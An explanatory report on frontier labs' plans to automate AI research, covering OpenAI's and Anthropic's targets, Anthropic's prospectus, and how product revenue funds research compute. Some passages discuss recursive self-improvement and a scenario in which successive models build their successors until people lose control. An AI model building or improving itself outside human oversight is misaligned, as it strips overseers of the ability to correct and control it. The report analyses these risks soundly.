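# Commercial AI products and the automation of AI research at frontier labs

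## What does it mean to automate AI research, and where do products come in?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to larger technology firms. Frontier labs sell products that run on their models, mainly chatbots and coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision). Several of them also want AI to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments, which people in the field call AI research automation. Selling products and automating research draw on the same models, staff, money and computing power, or "compute".

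### How a lab makes a model

A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes the usual division of a model's life, in which engineers first train the model on data and can then put it to use. Using a trained model is called inference.

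Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training then refines the model. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes post-training as a way to improve reasoning and reduce harmful answers to malicious requests. Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming problem, the score might be whether the code passes its tests.

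A large training run comes after many smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an idea reaches that stage. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge whether it helps, and build the infrastructure to try it at scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. Only ideas that pass all these steps go into a core training run, which produces one of the company's main models. A failure at any step can delay everything else, so faster coding alone does not necessarily speed up research.

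### How a lab sells it

Labs charge for a finished model in two main ways. One is an app with a flat monthly subscription that covers use up to the plan's limits. The other is an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. API customers pay for each token, a word or part of a word, in the text they send and receive.

The two channels attract different customers. In its research on how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) treats conversations in the Claude app as consumer use and API traffic as mostly business use. Labs have also relied on the two channels to different degrees. In mid-2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that most of the company's revenue came through its API, while OpenAI relied more on ChatGPT. Prices differ by model. Claude Fable 5 cost about twice as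 much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

Serving means running a finished model to answer customers. A lab has to use chip time for every answer, so it needs more chips as it gains customers, whereas a conventional software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost.

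### The six phases of AI research

Measuring how much AI research is now done by AI requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually take such lists from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help, because it starts with tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposed a more detailed list of over sixty AI research and development (R&D) tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since used the same categories to sort the work of its own coding agents.

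| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing which of several ideas gets the chips this month |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Planning an experiment to show whether a new training method helps |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving | Watching a training run and restarting it after a crash |
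| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Working out why a model did worse than expected on a test |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

The "run" phase includes keeping the service stable for paying customers, so this list of research tasks already includes product work. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly counts building the software through which users reach a model as part of AI research and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI R&D more narrowly, as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Keeping a chatbot online at a busy hour would not obviously qualify. The share of its R&D that a lab says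 it has automated therefore depends partly on what the lab counts as R&D.

Toner and colleagues also sort the work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs, collect data and keep experiments from crashing. The two jobs overlap, but at the time of the July 2025 workshop, AI was helping mostly with engineering. One participant from a frontier lab had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (the practice settings in which a model attempts problems during training), far more than he could have made himself.

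OpenAI found that its researchers' use of coding agents grew in all six phases of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. That fraction is measured in tokens, so it probably understates the agents' role in planning. A decision to drop a research direction might take one paragraph, while the code to pursue it might take thousands of lines.

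Epoch AI's list is also limited, as Epoch acknowledges, because it describes how people do AI research today. AI systems that can pass results to one another directly may not need memos, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble any human workflow.

### Assisting, carrying out a task, choosing the task

The phrase "AI does research" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how much a person still has to supply.

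AI can assist with research while a person directs the work throughout. For example, a researcher asks it to explain unfamiliar code or find a bug, reviews the answer, and carries on.

AI can also carry out a task that someone else has defined, in more or less detail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two examples. "The export button isn't working, please fix it" specifies nearly everything, while a request to find out why a network slows down under heavy load specifies only the goal. OpenAI's "research intern" also belongs in this group, since the company uses the phrase for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI considered this goal met and was aiming for an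 automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Automating AI research can also mean having AI choose what to study. Anthropic's example is deciding what a team should build next quarter, which the company leaves to its most senior people.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how far AI can go without making that last kind of choice. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, so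 this was still a defined task, though a very large one. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI "assists". At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch says the ratings are subjective. Each task, including choosing a research direction, is rated separately, so a lab could reach 4 on nearly everything in the "build" and "run" phases and stay near 1 in "decide".

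Anthropic argues that if AI stayed weak at choosing, it would matter less than people suppose. Most progress in AI is incremental, it says, and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which AI already does well. But the parts of a process that AI can't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If people spend a tenth of a project's time on choices that AI cannot make, the project would finish only ten times faster even if AI did everything else instantly. Anthropic accepts this arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, and says human review of code has already become a bottleneck inside the company. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

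### Recursive self-improvement

The most extreme form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds a more capable successor that can then do the same. It is "full" when it needs no human input. The idea is much older than the labs, since the mathematician I. J. Good argued in the mid-1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could improve on its own design, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

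People now also use the term more loosely. Help Net Security's article applies it to AI that helps to develop more capable AI, and OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in current systems. In this loose sense it has plainly begun, since labs use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet." Some of the public disagreement is about which meaning people are using. *RSI Is the New AGI*, another DeepLearning.AI article, collects objections from observers who see a great distance between coding agents, which respond to engineers' requests, and a system that manages the whole effort. One of them, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and compute as further obstacles.

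No lab reports having fully automated its AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rated the company's own R&D on Epoch's scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic put about a quarter of the work at the "leads" level and none at full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, full autonomy would require an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

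These are the companies' own accounts, but there is some outside evidence for Anthropic. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November 2026 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That wording comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also said Anthropic had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's reasoning harder to check.

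There may never be a clear moment when research becomes automated. Hyperdimensional expects it to arrive by degrees, almost entirely behind closed doors.

### Where products come in

A lab can use a finished model to help build its successor, either by selling the model and spending the proceeds on research or by using the model in the research itself.

Sales matter because compute is expensive and the independent labs rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. Some users of the labs' products pay, and that revenue helps cover the rent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole.

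The direct route is internal use, where a lab uses its own model in its own work, whether or not the model is on sale. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model before the public can. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. Those are the prices customers pay, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

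Both routes need chips. A lab divides its supply between serving customers and research compute, which covers experiments, training and internal use. Chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and engineers repairing the chatbot have less time to improve the next model. Labs can't always move chips between the two uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to switch those chips to research. Where a lab can choose, the choice is largely about timing, because serving customers this year leaves fewer chips for experiments but may bring in money to buy more chips next year.

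## What do the labs say they are trying to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly described how they expect AI to take over more of the work of building AI. Their statements include targets, forecasts, measurements of their own work and, in Anthropic's case, a share prospectus. Each kind has its own bias. An ambitious target can attract recruits and investors, and missing it may do the lab little harm. A measurement describes what has already happened, but the lab decides what to count and publish. A company writes a prospectus to sell shares, and US law makes it liable for misleading statements there, so it has reason to include long warnings as well.

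These two companies' statements are not evidence of what Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI or the Chinese labs intend. Those labs have different owners and funding. OpenAI notes that other organisations also publish measurements.

### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out the company's plans on a livestream. Pachocki said OpenAI would have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* calls this the company's first official timeline for AI research. The Information described AI that can do research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

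Altman called research, product and infrastructure the three pillars of OpenAI's work, all essential to making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) useful in practice. The product would be a personal AGI that helps people at work and at home, connected to ChatGPT, a web browser called Atlas and future devices. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. An automated researcher would need a great deal of compute, so the research targets also gave partners and investors a reason for this spending.

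OpenAI's leaders have since stressed different aims. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) reported that the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. The project was to combine its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, a piece on the company's plans for that year, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo predicted that the leader in AI would be the company that turns frontier research into products people find useful. These two aims could lead to different choices when chips are short.

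The wording of the 2028 target has also changed. The Decoder reported a "fully autonomous" researcher, but in September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". Such a system might choose its own questions while people could still redirect or stop it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) expects a similar system, one that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input than today's systems. Under the new wording, OpenAI could meet its target in March 2028 without reaching full recursive self-improvement.

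OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the research-intern target. The term "intern" was loosely defined in October 2025. By March 2026, Heaven was reporting a more specific standard of tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's September definition further limited this to well-defined tasks done under human direction.

In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He was speaking at a conference where young AI PhDs were queuing to meet OpenAI's recruiters.

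OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't contradict a target that allows for human direction. Agents that need this much help are still far from running independent projects, which was the original goal for 2028.

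OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This compares how long agents ran with how long people worked, counting eight hours as a workday, so an agent that ran for eight hours and achieved nothing would still add a workday. Kahn presents the figure as agents producing more than three days of research output for each human day, but it does not measure output.

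### Does OpenAI want full recursive self-improvement?

OpenAI has committed itself to automating research but has been more cautious about removing people from the process altogether. In a September report, it listed several benefits of automated research but said these did not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. It wrote that the decision to go ahead should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. In the same report, OpenAI called progress toward "aligned" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems reliably act as people intend, important for its mission.

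In a second report, on 18 November, OpenAI added that its reporting on research acceleration does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Across the two reports, OpenAI commits to making progress in that direction but leaves open whether it will pursue full recursive self-improvement.

The value of this caveat depends on what would separate an automated researcher from full recursive self-improvement. If many technical problems remained after March 2028, OpenAI would have time to decide. If the system could already do the work and people were mainly approving it, the last step might only require them to stop checking, and competition could make that tempting. Pachocki appears to have this problem in mind when he writes, in an essay that Kahn quotes, that the core challenge of automating AI research is not "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people part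 of the continued improvement.

OpenAI also wants governments to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This rule would make it harder for a lab to achieve recursive self-improvement unnoticed, but would not by itself prevent a lab from doing so.

### Anthropic's forecast and its three futures

In May 2026 Anthropic published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that has since produced much of its public writing on recursive self-improvement. The company said it was seeing early signs of AI speeding up AI research. The same week, co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

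Clark's date falls only nine months after OpenAI's, but he was forecasting a more extreme event and did not promise that Anthropic would bring it about. OpenAI's date is a target for a system of its own, which people would supervise.

*When AI builds itself*, which Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote for the institute in June, gives the fuller account. It divides Anthropic's history into stages, from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to today's agents, which can delegate hours of work to other agents. The next stage, dated "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves and Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself.

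Anthropic sets out three ways things could go from here:

- **Progress stalls.** Larger models might stop bringing large gains, or chips and electricity might run short. Good research judgement might also require a new idea that nobody has had yet. Today's AI would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- **AI does most of the work, and people direct it.** People choose the research directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
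- **AI builds its own successors.** Compute, and the discovery of more efficient methods, would set the pace of progress. People would mostly oversee and check an expanding "virtual lab". Faults in today's models could grow more frequent as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

Anthropic thinks the second future is the most likely. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But it admits that such curves can flatten, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement.

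That judgement largely determines whether the second future would lead to the third, and Anthropic tried to measure it. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64%.

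The test favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the person made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models have become better at spotting some human mistakes, but good researchers still usually choose better than they do. The test also covers only choices within a project, so it gives little evidence of how well models judge which projects are worth starting.

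### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of a listing on the Nasdaq. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, repeats it.

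New shareholders will have limited power over how the company pursues this purpose. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus in detail two days after its release, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

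The passages that Reuters quoted from an earlier draft support part of that reading. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in that draft that new models drive customers' use and revenue, and that it therefore needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. AI that speeds up research would help Anthropic keep to that schedule, which gives it a clear commercial reason to want to automate research.

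However, a lab that needs frequent releases does not necessarily need recursive self-improvement. It might keep up the pace by having people direct large numbers of agents, as in the future Anthropic considers most likely. Prospectuses also routinely warn that a company could fall behind if its plans fail, so a warning about rivals in a prospectus is weaker evidence of strategy than one in an internal memo.

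It is unclear whether Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean full or partial automation. In June it used the phrase for agents that build and train models themselves. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic wrote in an amended version of the prospectus that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous development of new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If the phrase means the same thing to investors as it did in June, Anthropic's business depends on something it does not yet know how to do safely. If it also covers partial automation, the plan is already under way, and the amendment mainly describes a limit on how far Anthropic can take it for now.

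The amendment also describes an earlier warning point, Anthropic's internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", which the company told investors it may reach soon. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but its evaluation was continuing. It admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately, and that it might fail to notice a future one in time. It was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on safeguards for powerful models, to preserve human control over their development.

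Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. The Indian Express points out that about 80 of the document's 261 pages of main text cover risks, while 48 describe the business, and that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz finds the treatment of existential risk brief and thinks the company downplays the danger to sound normal. The length of the risk section doesn't show that the prospectus is candid, because lawyers have reason to include every risk, likely or not.

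In the same prospectus, Anthropic says it believes abundant AI will change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did, as quoted by Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. They also report that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June. The public therefore cannot scrutinise OpenAI's account of its strategy for investors in the same way, and anyone comparing the companies has to use Anthropic's prospectus for one and OpenAI's blog posts and presentations for the other.

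### How the two positions compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Company target: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Jack Clark's forecast: a better than 60% chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 |
| People's role | Supervising the automated researcher | Choosing directions and judging results, in the future it thinks likeliest |
| Full recursive self-improvement | Says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue it | Does not currently expect to be able to do it safely without meaningful human oversight |

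Both companies are therefore working toward AI that does most of the research while people oversee it. They give different reasons for their reluctance to go further. OpenAI treats going further partly as a decision for the public, and it also cites unsolved safety problems. Anthropic's statement to investors concerns what it can do safely. A technical advance could remove that stated obstacle without any public decision, although Anthropic also wants governments and outside researchers involved.

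### Why automate AI research?

The simplest reason OpenAI gives for automating research is that it can make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that more people can benefit from it. For example, an agent might find a way to train a model with fewer chips, or to produce the same answer with less computation, and it could do this under human supervision. The lab would also benefit, because using less computation to answer customers would leave more chips for research.

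Anthropic puts more weight on science. It expects a system that can do AI research to have skills that carry over to other fields, including medicine. But it accepts that much of the world would not speed up to match. Clinical trials take time, and even the most intelligent system could not know the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades had passed. Labs could also pursue these benefits more directly by applying today's models to science now. Automating AI research first would be better for science only if the improved models arrived soon enough to make up for the compute and effort spent building them.

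Both companies also hope that AI will do safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can work on alignment. In Anthropic's April experiment, Claude agents made rapid progress on a safety problem that people had chosen, which gives this argument some support. But such a system could also make models more capable, and OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its amended prospectus.

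The outcome therefore depends partly on how much of the automated work goes to safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research compute to safety during a sample week in July. Within AI-driven research, the share was 12%. One week is a small sample, and compute is an incomplete measure of effort, since some safety work depends more on people than on compute.

Pachocki makes a related argument in the essay that Kahn quotes, where he calls the need for defensive systems the strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn considers this circular, because Pachocki's answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is stronger if someone else will build dangerous systems anyway, since defenders would then need models of similar ability. It is weaker if the leading labs are the main source of the danger, because they could reduce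 it by moving more slowly.

Computer security shows both the promise of this approach and its limits. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security effort, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the main constraint on defenders is now fixing such flaws rather than finding them. An even more capable model would help most if it also sped up repairs.

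The remaining reason is competition. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up, and that developers who continued while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic also told investors that it needs to keep releasing new models to compete.

Competition also gives labs a reason to automate more of their research than their other aims require. A lab could pursue cheaper models, scientific advances and better safety methods while people continued to direct the research. But if a rival moved faster by removing people from some research decisions, the lab would be under pressure to do the same.

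## How do sales pay for research, and who gets the computing power?

In the first half of 2025, investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research. A year later, its customers were paying far more than it cost to serve them, and the surplus exceeded its spending on research compute. OpenAI, where more than 90% of users pay nothing, still spends about twice what it earns.

The figures for Anthropic come mainly from its prospectus. Most of the OpenAI figures come from investor presentations that reached the press, or from estimates based on them.

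### How Anthropic's customers came to cover its research

In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported its revenue, its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It did not report how much compute went to research. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates this by subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access to Claude could have cost from the total spending.

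| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

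The last row is a minimum, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. If it does, customers used fewer chips than the table suggests and the rest of the company used more. The row also probably includes Claude use by staff outside research.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about $140 million left after serving its customers, while training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion. Investors had to make up the difference.

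In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left. It spent about $3.2 billion of that on sales, marketing and partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Most of this was fees to partners, including the cloud companies that resell Claude. The remaining $10.7 billion was almost twice the estimated cost of research, but after salaries and other expenses Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

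As Anthropic's sales grew, so did its spending on compute for training, research and internal use. Its total compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years, and by these estimates about $4.7 billion of the increase went to those uses, raising their share of all compute from about half to two-thirds.

This was possible because serving costs grew much more slowly than sales. Revenue rose fourteenfold, while the cost of revenue rose only 2.3-fold. This may be partly because each new model can do the same work with less computation. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September, than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that its margins did not shrink. That release came too late to affect the half-year figures, but it shows how research can lower serving costs.

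A shortage of chips also held serving costs down. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it could supply. With more chips, it would presumably have served more customers and spent more on serving them.

Even during this shortage, Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its compute for itself. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to serving customers at the same average price, it could have earned about $4 billion more in six months. The true figure would probably be lower, because the extra customers might have paid less and some of the chips might not have been suited to serving them. But a company that cared only about this year's sales would have moved at least some of that compute.

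Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource that it assigns wherever it will be most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. It has not disclosed how it compares the productivity of an experiment with that of a sale.

### OpenAI's split moved the other way

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to the press reports that Epoch AI uses. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, which leaves roughly $2 billion for serving models to users. In 2025 spending rose to $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the split that year as roughly even, which would be about $8 billion each.

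OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by more than half, while research's share of its total compute spending fell from nearly three-quarters to about half. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving, which puts research at about 60% of the two combined.

The two companies' customers probably explain much of the difference. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, only 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI also uses chips to answer the users who don't pay, and has begun to show advertisements to earn money from the service. Anthropic relies more on customers who pay by the token, so more use usually brings in more revenue.

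Accounting differences may hide part of the gap. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own cloud customers, and includes them in its costs. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, it paid for the chips itself. If OpenAI's figures included those chips, its serving share would be even higher.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

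*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese labs that had published their research spending before listing in Hong Kong. They estimated the computation behind each released model, converted it into dollars using likely chip prices and efficiency, and compared the result with the lab's total spending on research compute.

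| Lab | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares have wide margins of error, and one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total. They also measure money rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy less computation than a dollar spent on final training. Still, final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three labs, which differ greatly in size and business.

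When customers and researchers compete for chips, experiments are the easiest thing for a lab to cut. Interrupting a final training run delays the lab's next product. Postponing some experiments does much less immediate harm, although the lab may then learn more slowly which ideas to put into that product.

### The latest figures

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to its use of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

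In total, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months, more than in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Meanwhile, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

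OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% over the same quarter, to $10 billion. Its reported operating loss was $10.9 billion. Including employees' share-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, including share-based pay | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
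| Compute spending | Nearly $10 billion in the quarter | About $50 billion planned for the year |

OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on computing power in 2026 as it did in 2025, well above the $35 billion of revenue it expects this year. Dina reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion.

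### What investors and lenders pay for

Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of September 2026. The company still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its share sale in November raised more than $100 billion. According to its 17 November filing, Anthropic was selling about 97% of the shares on offer, so nearly all of the proceeds would go to the company rather than to existing shareholders.

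Anthropic has therefore spent little of this money, on balance, and most of it is now available to pay for compute that has yet to arrive. (The company's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 suggests otherwise, but most of that is an accounting charge. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes that some lenders can swap for its shares, and accounting rules count their gain as Anthropic's loss.)

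Some of the largest investors are also suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, sell Claude and build competing models. Critics call such arrangements circular because a cloud company can invest in a lab and receive some of the money back as rent. The lab still gets to use the chips, but the supplier's sales then depend partly on its own willingness to keep investing, so those sales are weaker evidence that final customers want the product.

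Lenders provide another part, and their contracts show most clearly why sales matter beyond the cash they bring in. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure while earning at a rate of less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders came to provide nearly all of that sum. For the chips, they committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy computing systems built around TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

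The lenders were therefore relying on sales that Anthropic had not yet made. To reassure them, the chipmaker Broadcom, which profits when labs use more TPUs, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the loans. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so the higher rate reflects more than doubt about Anthropic.

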